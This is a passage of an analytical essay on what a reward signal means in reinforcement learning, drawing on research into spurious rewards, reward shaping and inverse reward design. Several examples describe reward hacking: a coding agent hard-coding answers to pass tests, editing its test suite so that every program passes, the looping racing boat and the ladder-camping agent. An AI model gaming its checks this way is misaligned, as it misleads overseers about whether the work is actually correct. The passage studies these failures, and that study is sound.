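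More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain in accuracy. If 95.6% of the answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B contained code, and accuracy hadn't changed for either the answers with code or those without it, overall accuracy would rise to about 59%, a gain of 10 points instead of the actual 21. Shao and colleagues offer code only as a case study and mention less repetition as another habit that training can bring out.

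### Contamination and the dispute over clipping

The test problems may also have been in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's figure was zero. Wu and colleagues then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model's accuracy. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, correct rewards also had a clear advantage on a 2025 competition whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed accuracy on that competition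 by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format made the untrained Qwen model much less accurate, and that much of its apparent improvement only restored the accuracy it could reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in a set of papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised ones. They argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

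Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. Wu and colleagues accept the clipping explanation but think that clipping brings out memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to have located the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts as leaked any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, so it is weak evidence that leakage caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues argue that clipping provides no useful learning signal and only makes the model's outputs less varied, which may help or hurt. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen-family model, and conclude that contamination can't explain everything. They cite a contrary study by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

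The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, left the exact mechanism behind the gains from random rewards to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision attributes those gains to clipping and says they don't reflect genuine improvements in capability. The conference version advises researchers to run such rewards as a control. Measured against that control, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from correct rewards depended on the rewards being correct.

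These results support the claim that a reward's effect depends on the algorithm and on the model's existing habits. On the training-role view, a coin-toss reward means one thing for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and another for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, even if the tosses are identical. The arithmetic experiment limits this conclusion, because when the model had no remembered answers to fall back on, what the reward measured determined whether it improved steadily or collapsed.

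### Designers, planners and errors

Engineers choose rewards for what they represent. Someone who wants working software rewards passed tests, because it is much easier to describe a good result than to work out which habits in a network would produce it. A defender of the training-role view can accept this as a fact about how engineers work. Rewarding passed tests is a good choice if it strengthens good programming, and engineers would stop doing it if it didn't. But what a reward measures is usually their best guide to what it will strengthen, so they can't design one by thinking about training updates alone.

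The view also doesn't fit systems that use a reward to plan. Suppose a coding assistant writes ten programs, runs a scoring function on each and submits the one with the highest score. The score is the assistant's target, even though it doesn't update the weights. If the developers replace the scoring function, the assistant's choices change at once, and if the function has a flaw, the assistant will submit a program that exploits it whenever that program scores highest.

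Turner limits his argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising expected reward, would pursue reward, but doubts that any practical training method leads to something like it. He suggests that the important factor may be how much of a system's computation goes into searching for good actions while it runs. This limit is sensible, but it means the training-role view covers only one use of reward. The coding assistant could have learned to program from the same scoring function it now uses to choose, and the view would explain only the function's role in training.

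This view has more trouble explaining errors. When a crashed server sends a 0 for a correct program, the update makes that program less likely. Under the measurement view, this 0 is an error, but it can't be one under the training-role view, because there the 0 means only the change it made. Even the term "spurious reward" depends on an outside standard, since Chen and colleagues define it as feedback misaligned with the true reward.

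A defender of this view can say that the 0 was harmful rather than false, just as a drug can harm a patient without being false. Developers then judge a reward by the model it produces, as in the definition from *RDA*, and that is often all they need. But a crashed server that makes a model less likely to write correct code can do the same damage as a working test suite that makes it more likely to hard-code. Developers would repair the server in the first case and rewrite the tests in the second, and they can't tell which to do from the effect on the model.

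## The view that a reward means the ranking of outcomes it produces

Giving the coding agent a reward of 10 for a pass and 9 for a failure, instead of 1 and 0, changes neither the ranking of policies nor the GRPO updates. A policy that passes with probability p now gets an average reward of 9 + p instead of p. Every policy's average rises by 9, so their order stays the same. On the preference-role view, the reward keeps its meaning because that meaning is the ranking it produces, and the 9 has no meaning on its own.

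The idea comes from utility theory, which uses numbers to represent preferences. If someone prefers a successful drive to staying parked, and staying parked to a crash, any three descending numbers represent that order. Preferences between gambles narrow the choice of numbers. In the slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a self-driving car 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Few people would agree with that ranking, even though the three outcomes are in the right order.

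Under this reward, driving and parking are equally good when the chance of a crash is one in six. Given the 10 and the 0, the −50 sets that break-even chance. Doubling all three numbers, or adding 7 to each, leaves it unchanged. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if preferences between gambles meet four conditions, numbers can represent them, and only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

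The view is attractive in practice mainly because it lets developers find faults in a reward without training anything. Knox describes a review of published reward functions for autonomous driving, nine of which allowed a comparison between staying parked and driving well until a crash halfway. Seven of the nine ranked the crash higher. For example, if a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and then loses 1 for crashing, it totals 3, while a parked car totals 0.

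### When a reward can represent a goal

Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out what conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories.

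Their first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Completeness requires preferring one of any two gambles or being indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

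These four conditions are enough if the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, because the reward can then be defined as the change in utility the step brings. But most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and for this Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the histories. Suppose, for example, that γ is 1 and a coin toss decides which of two software releases someone gets. If one of the releases would come a week late if chosen, they must not care which one it is, even if one release is far better.

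A Markov reward represents the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. The utility u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where r is the reward. The hypothesis is therefore true of some goals and false of others.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan doubt that any two outcomes can always be ranked (completeness), because values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable. A written specification with honesty and kindness as goals may likewise leave some pairs of answers unranked, whereas a reward that adds up a score for each goal ranks every pair.

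Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a budget can violate independence. Suppose the developers want as many finished tasks as possible at an expected cost of at most $100. Plan A finishes 5 tasks for $100, plan B finishes 8 for $120, and plan C does nothing. The developers prefer A to B because B is over budget. But a coin toss between B and C averages 4 tasks for $60, and one between A and C averages 2.5 tasks for $50. Both tosses are within budget, so the developers prefer the one that includes B. No reward reproduces these preferences. The developers could replace the limit with a penalty for each dollar spent, but that would be a different goal.

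### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Some ordinary tasks also fail the fifth condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues) describes an agent on a grid whose task is to keep moving in any one direction. Four policies are acceptable, but if the state records only the agent's location, no Markov reward ranks those four above all the others.

A smaller example shows why. A coding agent edits two files, and its developers accept either tabs in both or spaces in both. The reward depends only on the current file and the choice made there. The total rewards for the two consistent policies then add up to the same amount as the totals for the two mixed policies, because both sums contain the same four rewards. So the consistent policies can't both earn more than both mixed ones.

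Including the first choice in the state solves this, because the reward can then be higher when the second choice matches it. The same approach works for some goals that involve risk. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do that only if the state includes the first payment. The goals a Markov reward can express therefore depend on what the designers include in the state.

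Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or reports that none exists.

No reward can express a preference about what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. Two coding agents may differ only in how they would respond to a request to delete a database. If nobody makes that request, they produce the same histories and receive the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, which makes sense for someone who cares only about outcomes. But developers can seldom be sure which situations will arise, so they have good reason to care how the agents would respond.

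### Changing the payments without changing the ranking

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies future rewards once for every step it has to wait. This is potential-based shaping.

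Suppose an agent goes from A through B to a goal with a reward of 1, with γ = 1, Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(goal) = 0. The agent receives 5 for the step to B and 1 − 5 = −4 for the step from B to the goal, for a total of 1. If it goes back from B to A instead, it loses the 5. The table compares this with a plain bonus of 5 for entering B.

| Route | Original reward | With shaping | With plain bonus |
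|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → goal | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| A → B → A | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ten loops, then the goal | 1 | 1 | 56 |

Shaping works because the potentials cancel. Each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the first and last potentials remain in the total. If the last is zero, shaping changes the total for every route from the same start by the same amount, −Φ(start). The cancellation fails if the designer uses different discount factors in F and the agent's objective, or lets an episode end in a state with a positive potential. An agent that runs out of time at B would keep the 5 it gained from shaping, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal.

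On the preference-role view, the shaped reward means the same as the original, and the plain bonus means something else. Yet the shaped reward looks much more like the plain bonus than the original, since both give 5 for the first step.

### When a reward pays for the means

The best-known case of a plain bonus is a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016. The designers wanted the boat to finish its laps quickly and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without completing the lap.

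*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyses how small such an error can be. Its main example has three states. An agent waits in a common state, which it leaves with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or go on to a terminal goal that has a reward of M and sends it back to the start. Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always goes on to the goal averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose a proxy changes the reward in the instrumental state from −1 to 5. Under the proxy, staying there forever averages 5 per step, while always going on to the goal averages about 1.03. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to stay, which gives a true average of −1, the lowest possible.

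The paper distinguishes a state's reward from its value, which includes the rewards that the state leads to. The instrumental state has a low reward and a high value. The paper proves that if a proxy mixes even a small fixed share of value into the reward, the best policy for the proxy gets stuck in this way, provided M is large enough and ε is small enough. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper says that its definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems.

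Shaping can use the same values safely. If a designer sets Φ to the value of each state, the agent gains reward by moving to a better state and loses the same amount by leaving it. The proxy in the three-state example, by contrast, keeps giving reward as long as the agent stays.

Developers can also make this mistake without writing a bonus. Many systems learn a reward from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour. People often choose behaviour for its later results, but the usual learning method treats their choices as evidence of immediate reward. The paper proves that, in the simplest case, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder that leads to a key and stayed there. It could keep collecting reward on the top rung indefinitely, whereas completing the level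 would have ended the game.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, tested whether trained behaviour follows the ranking of outcomes or the individual rewards. Their agents were small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The agents had to identify a hidden target and could call tools that returned noisy clues, but each call reduced the reward for a correct answer. The task was small enough for the researchers to compute the best policy exactly.

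One group of agents earned a reward only for the final answer. Another earned a one-step reward for each call, based on how much the call immediately improved the agent's information, minus its cost. A third earned the final-answer reward plus potential-based rewards. The one-step reward can mislead an agent if, for example, two tools each return a 0 or a 1 and the target depends on whether the results match. The first call alone leaves the agent with even odds, so its one-step reward is negative, although both calls together determine the answer.

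The researchers then compared the agents' choices in situations where different strategies lead to different choices. Agents trained on outcomes and agents given potential-based rewards came closest to the best policy, which plans to the end of the task, even though the potential-based rewards arrived at every step. Agents with the one-step reward came closest to a rule that looks only one call ahead. When the researchers gave each call more credit for later progress, the ranking of actions shifted from the short-sighted rule to the planning one, and so did the agents' choices.

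This is good evidence that the ranking matters more than the individual rewards, at least for small tasks with hand-written rewards. A pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, showed the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards, but the researchers didn't test the potential-based reward on it. The results also don't show what happens when a reward preserves the ranking only approximately.

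### Which rewards count as the same

If two rewards are equivalent when they produce the same ranking, we still need to specify what they rank. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that this depends on what the rewards are used for. Two rewards are equivalent for a given use if swapping one for the other doesn't change the result. The use might be finding the best policy in one environment, or predicting which of two histories someone would choose.

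Suppose deploying a program succeeds half the time. One reward gives 10 for success and −10 for failure, and another gives 0 for both. Deploying is worth 0 on average under each, so the two are equivalent for choosing a policy. They still rank single histories differently, because only the first puts success above failure. If better servers raise the chance of success to 90%, deploying becomes worth 8 under the first reward but remains worth 0 under the second.

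By the same reasoning, data about rewards are good enough for a use if any two rewards that the data can't distinguish give the same result in that use. Someone who learned only how the policies rank at 50% couldn't tell these two rewards apart. The ranking would be enough for choosing a policy now, but not after the upgrade.

Even adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. It made no difference to the coding agent's 10 and 9 because every attempt earns exactly one reward. But if the designers of Sutton and Barto's maze robot added 2 to its reward of −1 per step, it would earn 1 per step and do best by never leaving. As Knox points out, such shifts preserve the best policies when all routes from a state have the same length, which isn't the case in a maze.

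Knox's grid example shows how two rewards can favour the same behaviour in one environment but not in another. The agent should reach a goal square as fast as possible. One reward expresses this directly by giving −1 for every step until the goal. Another gives 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. Both favour the shortest route, but Knox calls the second misaligned and asks what would happen if the goal moved.

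Take a corridor of five squares with the goal at the right-hand end, so that the second reward pays 0 for every step right and −1 for every step left. Now move the goal to the left-hand end, leave the reward as it is, and start the agent in the middle. Walking left to the goal earns −2. Pushing right for ever, even against the wall, earns 0, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the goal. With −1 for every step, walking left still earns −2, and every other policy earns less. The first reward adapts because it depends only on when the episode ends, whereas the second has the old route written into it. (An agent that had finished training before the move might go to the old place under either reward.)

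A defender of the preference-role view must say which environments count, as with Pope's two board-game rewards. If only the training environment counts, the defender can't explain what is wrong with Knox's second reward, because its best policies in that environment are the right ones. If every environment counts, this view also takes a good deal from the measurement view.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

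If a reward determines a ranking and an agent acts on that ranking, one might try to infer the reward from the agent's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't identify the reward, because behaviour results from a reward together with a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward.

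Suppose Alice always chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might value vegetables and pick what she values most, value ice cream and pick what she values least, or value neither and pick vegetables by reflex. All three explanations predict every choice correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because absurd pairs of reward and planner can be about as simple as sensible ones.

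The usual reply is to assume something about the planner, commonly that people choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value. If Alice then chose vegetables over ice cream 73% of the time, vegetables would be worth one unit more to her, on a scale that depends on how consistently she chooses. Skalse and colleagues study how much ambiguity remains under such assumptions. They note that observing someone in several tasks can reduce it, and that what remains is harmless if every candidate reward leads to the same decision. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the assumption about the planner has to come from something other than the behaviour. The ambiguity in Alice's case isn't harmless, because an assistant that assumed she picks what she values least would bring her ice cream.

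Despite the theorem, the preference-role view still works for a reward function that developers have written down, because they can compute its ranking from the code. With a trained model, they see only the behaviour, so the theorem limits what they can learn by applying the view.

### What the ranking leaves out

A robot that receives a reward only at the end of a long maze may never reach it, while one that also receives potential-based shaping rewards gets guidance from the first step. On the preference-role view, the two reward functions have the same meaning, so their meaning can't explain why a robot may learn from only one of them.

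Experiments with random rewards sharpen this problem. A coin-toss reward and a constant reward of one half both give every policy the same expected reward, so both rank all policies as equal. Yet under GRPO a constant reward changes nothing, while coin-toss rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A defender can reply that a reward's meaning is separate from its effect, just as two equivalent descriptions of a route may differ in how easy they are to follow. That reply is fair, but it gives up any claim that a reward's meaning alone predicts what training will produce.

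This view accounts better for errors in the signal. If the testing server crashes on a random 10% of attempts and sends a 0 each time, a policy that passes with probability p earns 0.9p on average, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If it crashes mostly on long programs, policies that write long programs fall in the ranking even when their code is correct. Developers can therefore tolerate the first fault more easily, although both faults give correct code a 0.

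The view also gives a clear definition of a misaligned reward, Knox's, as one whose ranking of outcomes differs from that of the people it is meant to serve. This definition compares two rankings, so it is more precise than the complaint that a measurement isn't what somebody wanted. But nothing in the reward's ranking makes the people's ranking the standard. A test suite that ranks hard-coding above honest work still produces a coherent ranking, and the developers can call it mistaken only because they installed the suite to find correct code.

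## The view that a reward means what its designers put it there to track

On the purpose view, a 1 means that the code is correct, because the developers installed the test suite to track correct code. It keeps that meaning even when the code is wrong, so a 1 for a hard-coded program is false in the same way as the reading of a stuck thermometer. The 0 that a correct program gets because the server crashed is also false.

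The view can also explain why developers repair the server but rewrite the tests. The server no longer does what they built it to do, whereas the test suite works as built but was a poor choice for the job. Adding hidden tests improves the same reward, because the reward is still supposed to track the same thing. These explanations depend on some fact that makes correct code, rather than passed tests, what the reward is supposed to track.

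### Functions from history and functions from use

Philosophers have looked for such facts in animals, which have no designers. In the theories of Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea, an internal state represents whatever condition in the world it has the function of carrying information about, and its history gives it that function. If a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, then the same pattern in a living frog has that function. When a drifting seed sets it off, the frog's state is wrong. Either natural selection or learning from feedback can provide this history.

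History doesn't always determine a single content. Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that backward-looking theories struggle to give a state a definite content while also allowing it to be wrong. The frog's state carried information about flies, but also about small dark moving things, and if it represents the latter, then responding to a seed is not a mistake. A test suite has the same problem, because among honest programs, the correct ones are always the ones that match the listed answers.

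Some philosophers treat training as the history that gives an AI system's states their functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the states and outputs of certain language models have meaning of their own because the models have the right causal and historical relations to the world. They think this is especially true of models trained on people's judgments of their answers. Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, argues that a model that performs only linguistic tasks cannot understand human language.

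A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, objects that AI systems are artefacts, so people's purposes should help determine their functions. It proposes that a system has the "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function even if its training only taught it to predict text. A part of the system gets its function from what it contributes to the whole.

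One objection is that engineers can't intend anything for the parts of a neural network, because they don't know what those parts do. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted durable concrete, and the minerals help make it durable by forming plates. According to the abstract, deployment functions also suit researchers who study a model's internals, since they mostly want to explain how it performs, or fails, in its current use.

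These theories concern states inside a system, but they can be extended to rewards. Suppose the coding agent has an internal state that predicts whether a program will score well, and training strengthened this state because it carried information about passing the test suite. If training also rewarded hard-coding, the state's history gives it the content "this will pass", which is accurate for a hard-coded program that passes. On this approach, the state's content is close to the measured quantity.

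The suite's history could also give it the function of tracking working software, if a company kept it through several projects because the resulting agents wrote working software. A suite in its first week would have no such function. Deployment functions avoid this delay, because the developers use the suite from the first day to produce an agent that writes working code. But the content then varies with the user. A student might use the same suite to train an agent to pass an automatically graded course, whatever the code is like, and for that student a hard-coded pass is a success. Ordinary measures can vary in the same way, as when a click counter measures server load for one team and readers' interest for another.

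Words such as "helpful" have a further source of content. Grindrod (2024) argues that we should judge the words a language model produces by theories of linguistic content, including Millikan's, instead of theories of mental content. By the same reasoning, "helpful" in a written objective has a meaning from its history among English speakers before any developer chooses a grader. (Whether a trained model picks up that meaning is a separate question.)

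### Reading a stated reward as evidence

A reward's purpose can't guide the system if it exists only in the designers' heads. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that tries to infer that purpose. The robot treats its given reward function as evidence about the intended reward and interprets it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

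In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. Suppose crossing lava would save the robot 1 unit of travel but lose it 10 if the lava is harmful. Before it considers Alice's reward, the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the lava being harmful and 0.5 to it being harmless.

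Alice's training maps contained no lava, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same routes as the one she wrote. The robot therefore learns nothing from the absence of a penalty, and the probabilities stay at 0.5. The expected gain from crossing is 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4, so the robot goes round. A robot that takes the reward literally counts a saving of 1 and no penalty, so it crosses.

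The general rule is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. With r* for the true reward, r̂ for the stated one and M for the training environment, the probability that a designer writes r̂ is

P(r̂ | r*, M) ∝ exp( β × E[ r* | the robot follows r̂ in M ] )

The expectation is the true reward that the robot would earn in training by following r̂. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, and at β = 0 she picks them at random. The robot multiplies this probability by its prior probability for each possible r* and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives its posterior, the probabilities it holds after reading the reward.

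Now suppose that Alice's training maps did contain lava and she still wrote no penalty. Let β be 1, and say she chose between ignoring lava and penalising it enough to keep the robot off. If lava is harmless, ignoring it gains 1, and she would ignore it with probability 0.73. If lava is harmful, ignoring it loses 9 overall, and she would ignore it about once in 8,000 times. The robot should now put the chance of harm at about 1 in 6,000 and cross. The reward function is the same as before, but the robot should do the opposite because Alice wrote it for maps that contained lava.

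Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to conversation. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The inference works only if the speaker knew whether all of them were red. Likewise, the missing penalty is informative only if Alice had considered lava.

This weakens the argument that two teams with opposite hopes but the same reward will train the same policy, because robots of this kind can behave differently if the teams wrote that reward for different environments. But if the teams also share an environment, and their robots share a prior, the robots will behave alike however much the teams' hopes differ. A reward's purpose can therefore include things that no robot could recover from the reward.

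### What the lava experiments tested

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. Robots that inferred the intended reward entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally.

In another version, the robot had two sensors. The reward relied on one of them, but only because the two always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A robot that took the reward literally could follow the reward's sensor into the lava, while a robot that inferred what the designers meant headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

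A harder version gave the robot no direct indicator of lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method worked about as well as before when the stated reward was a weighted sum of these numbers. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label some lava as target before the robot began to reason about rewards. None of these tests involved human designers, so they don't show how well the rule describes the mistakes people make.

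The robots also needed a cautious way of planning. In the example with a gain of −4, averaging over the two possibilities is enough to keep the robot off the lava. If the chance of harm were 5%, the expected gain would be +0.5, and a robot that used averages would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw a sample of possible rewards from its posterior and choose the route with the best worst case. This keeps the robot off unfamiliar lava, but it also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold.

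Designers can help by supplying more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines these as separate observations of one true reward. A single extra map with lava could have settled Alice's case. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible true rewards can differ from the rewards a designer is able to write, so the true reward may depend on things that the stated one omits. The prior must still give some probability to the true reward, or to something close to it, because otherwise the robot can't infer it from any amount of evidence.

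The usual training of language models includes no such inference. The policy gradient multiplies an update by the reward it is given, whether or not that reward is correct. For these models, the purpose view allows us to call a reward wrong, but we need the training-role view to explain the effect of that reward.

### Reward as evidence of value

A similar idea has appeared in the philosophy of mind. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what in people and animals corresponds to the reward of reinforcement learning, and finds that theorists require it to be both a simple, innate signal from which a brain can learn and what the creature is ultimately trying to achieve.

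Reward meets the first demand if it is the innate signal produced by food, sex or injury. But then science and love matter only as ways to get more of that signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. Reward meets the second demand if it is the achievement of a person's own goals, such as proving a theorem. But people learn such goals, and that learning would already have needed a goal to guide it.

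De Font-Reaulx solves this by giving the two roles to different things. The signal is evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, and the mind tries to maximise that quantity. He compares this to sight, where signals from the retina update a person's estimate of an object's distance, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina.

A standard learning rule shows where the two jobs come apart. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much future reward to expect from each state s, and after moving to a new state s′ it corrects V(s) by

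δ = [ r + V(s′) ] − V(s)

A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, with r = 1. If it expected nothing, δ is 1, and the sound comes to predict something good. In the usual model, r both teaches the mouse and is what the mouse is trying to get. In de Font-Reaulx's model, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ of each step, and the mouse observes only a signal o. The same rule still arrives at the right values, in simple environments where the learner can keep a separate estimate for every state, if the signal for each kind of step is correct on average:

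E[ o | s, a, s′ ] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

If a meal with a basic value of 2 produces signals of 1 and 3 equally often, the errors cancel. But if basic value depends on healthy eating and the signal tracks sugar, the errors don't cancel, and more meals won't correct the estimate. Likewise, if basic value depends on correct code, the errors from hard-coded programs don't cancel, because every such program produces a signal of 1 when its basic value is 0.

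De Font-Reaulx also claims that a rational agent of this kind has no reason to manufacture its own reward, because manufactured reward is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion that we learn to discount. Suppose the coding agent thinks its program has a 50% chance of being correct, and the normal test suite passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones. A pass then raises the chance to 90%. If the agent has edited the suite so that every program passes, a pass is no evidence of correctness, so the chance stays at 50%, and the edit hasn't improved the program.

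This works only if the agent has a model of where its signals come from. A mouse that learns by the rule above has no such model. If pressing a button produces a signal of 10, the mouse's estimate for pressing it rises to 10, because the signal there is no longer correct on average. So the proof that ordinary learning can converge doesn't show that ordinary learners will resist manufactured reward.

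Evidentialism does not refer to a designer either. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the agent's own mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and says that someone could optimise for holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. His dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, holds that rational agents represent value as they represent weight, as something independent of them that they can estimate from evidence. An AI system built this way could treat its reward as evidence of something its designers never wanted, so the designers would still have to make θ stand for correct code.

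### Learning the purpose from a person

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the agent's target in terms of a person. It describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee therefore tries to get coffee for the owner and doesn't start wanting coffee for itself.

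The game also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, worth 1.02, the robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second.

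### Designers who disagree or have not decided

This game has one person, who knows what she wants, and its inventors mention groups of people with competing objectives only as a possible extension. But suppose a company's security team installed a test suite to find safe code, and its product team installed the same suite to find fast code. If a fast but unsafe program passes and gets a reward of 1, it is hard to say whether that reward is true, because the two teams meant it to track different things.

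On Lewis's rule, a term that several things fit equally well names nothing, so the whole reward would have no meaning. A milder answer is that the 1 is true if it is true on both teams' purposes, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. A hard-coded program that works for nobody still receives a false 1, and only the disputed programs receive a 1 that is neither true nor false. This seems right for a test suite, where people agree about most cases, but it helps less with "helpful", where they may disagree about a large share of them.

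Treating the teams' disagreement as uncertainty works poorly. A robot can give each team's purpose a probability of 0.5, but this assumes that one of them is the true purpose and that evidence could show which. The same problem arises with cases that the developers never considered, such as the correct program that takes a week to run. If the robot asks the developers about such a case, they will settle the purpose from then on, but they won't be reporting one that already existed.

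### When the model of the designer is wrong

A robot that infers its purpose needs a model of how people express what they want, and that model may be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study one such mistake. In their terms, a literal person simply pursues an objective, while a pedagogic person acts so as to teach it. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is teaching. ("Literal" here has nothing to do with taking a stated reward at its word.)

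Suppose a robot sees someone walking along a pavement beside some grass, and at first thinks there is an even chance that walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that she may. A literal robot therefore lowers the chance that grass is allowed to one third, while a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero, which is a serious mistake if she wasn't teaching.

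Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a teacher always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. A teacher picks behaviour that helps a literal robot, so the two do at least as well as a literal robot with a literal person. That pair in turn does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person, because the literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person.

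They then tested the robots on recorded behaviour from 60 people who had moved through grid maps with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points. Some people earned points only for their own moves, while others, the teachers, knew that a learner would also watch them and earn points on their behalf. The robots had to work out which colours were safe. As the proof implies, the literal robot did better with the teachers than the pedagogic robot did with the non-teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better with the teachers than the pedagogic robot did, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

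One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it the same way. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who weren't teaching, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who were. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

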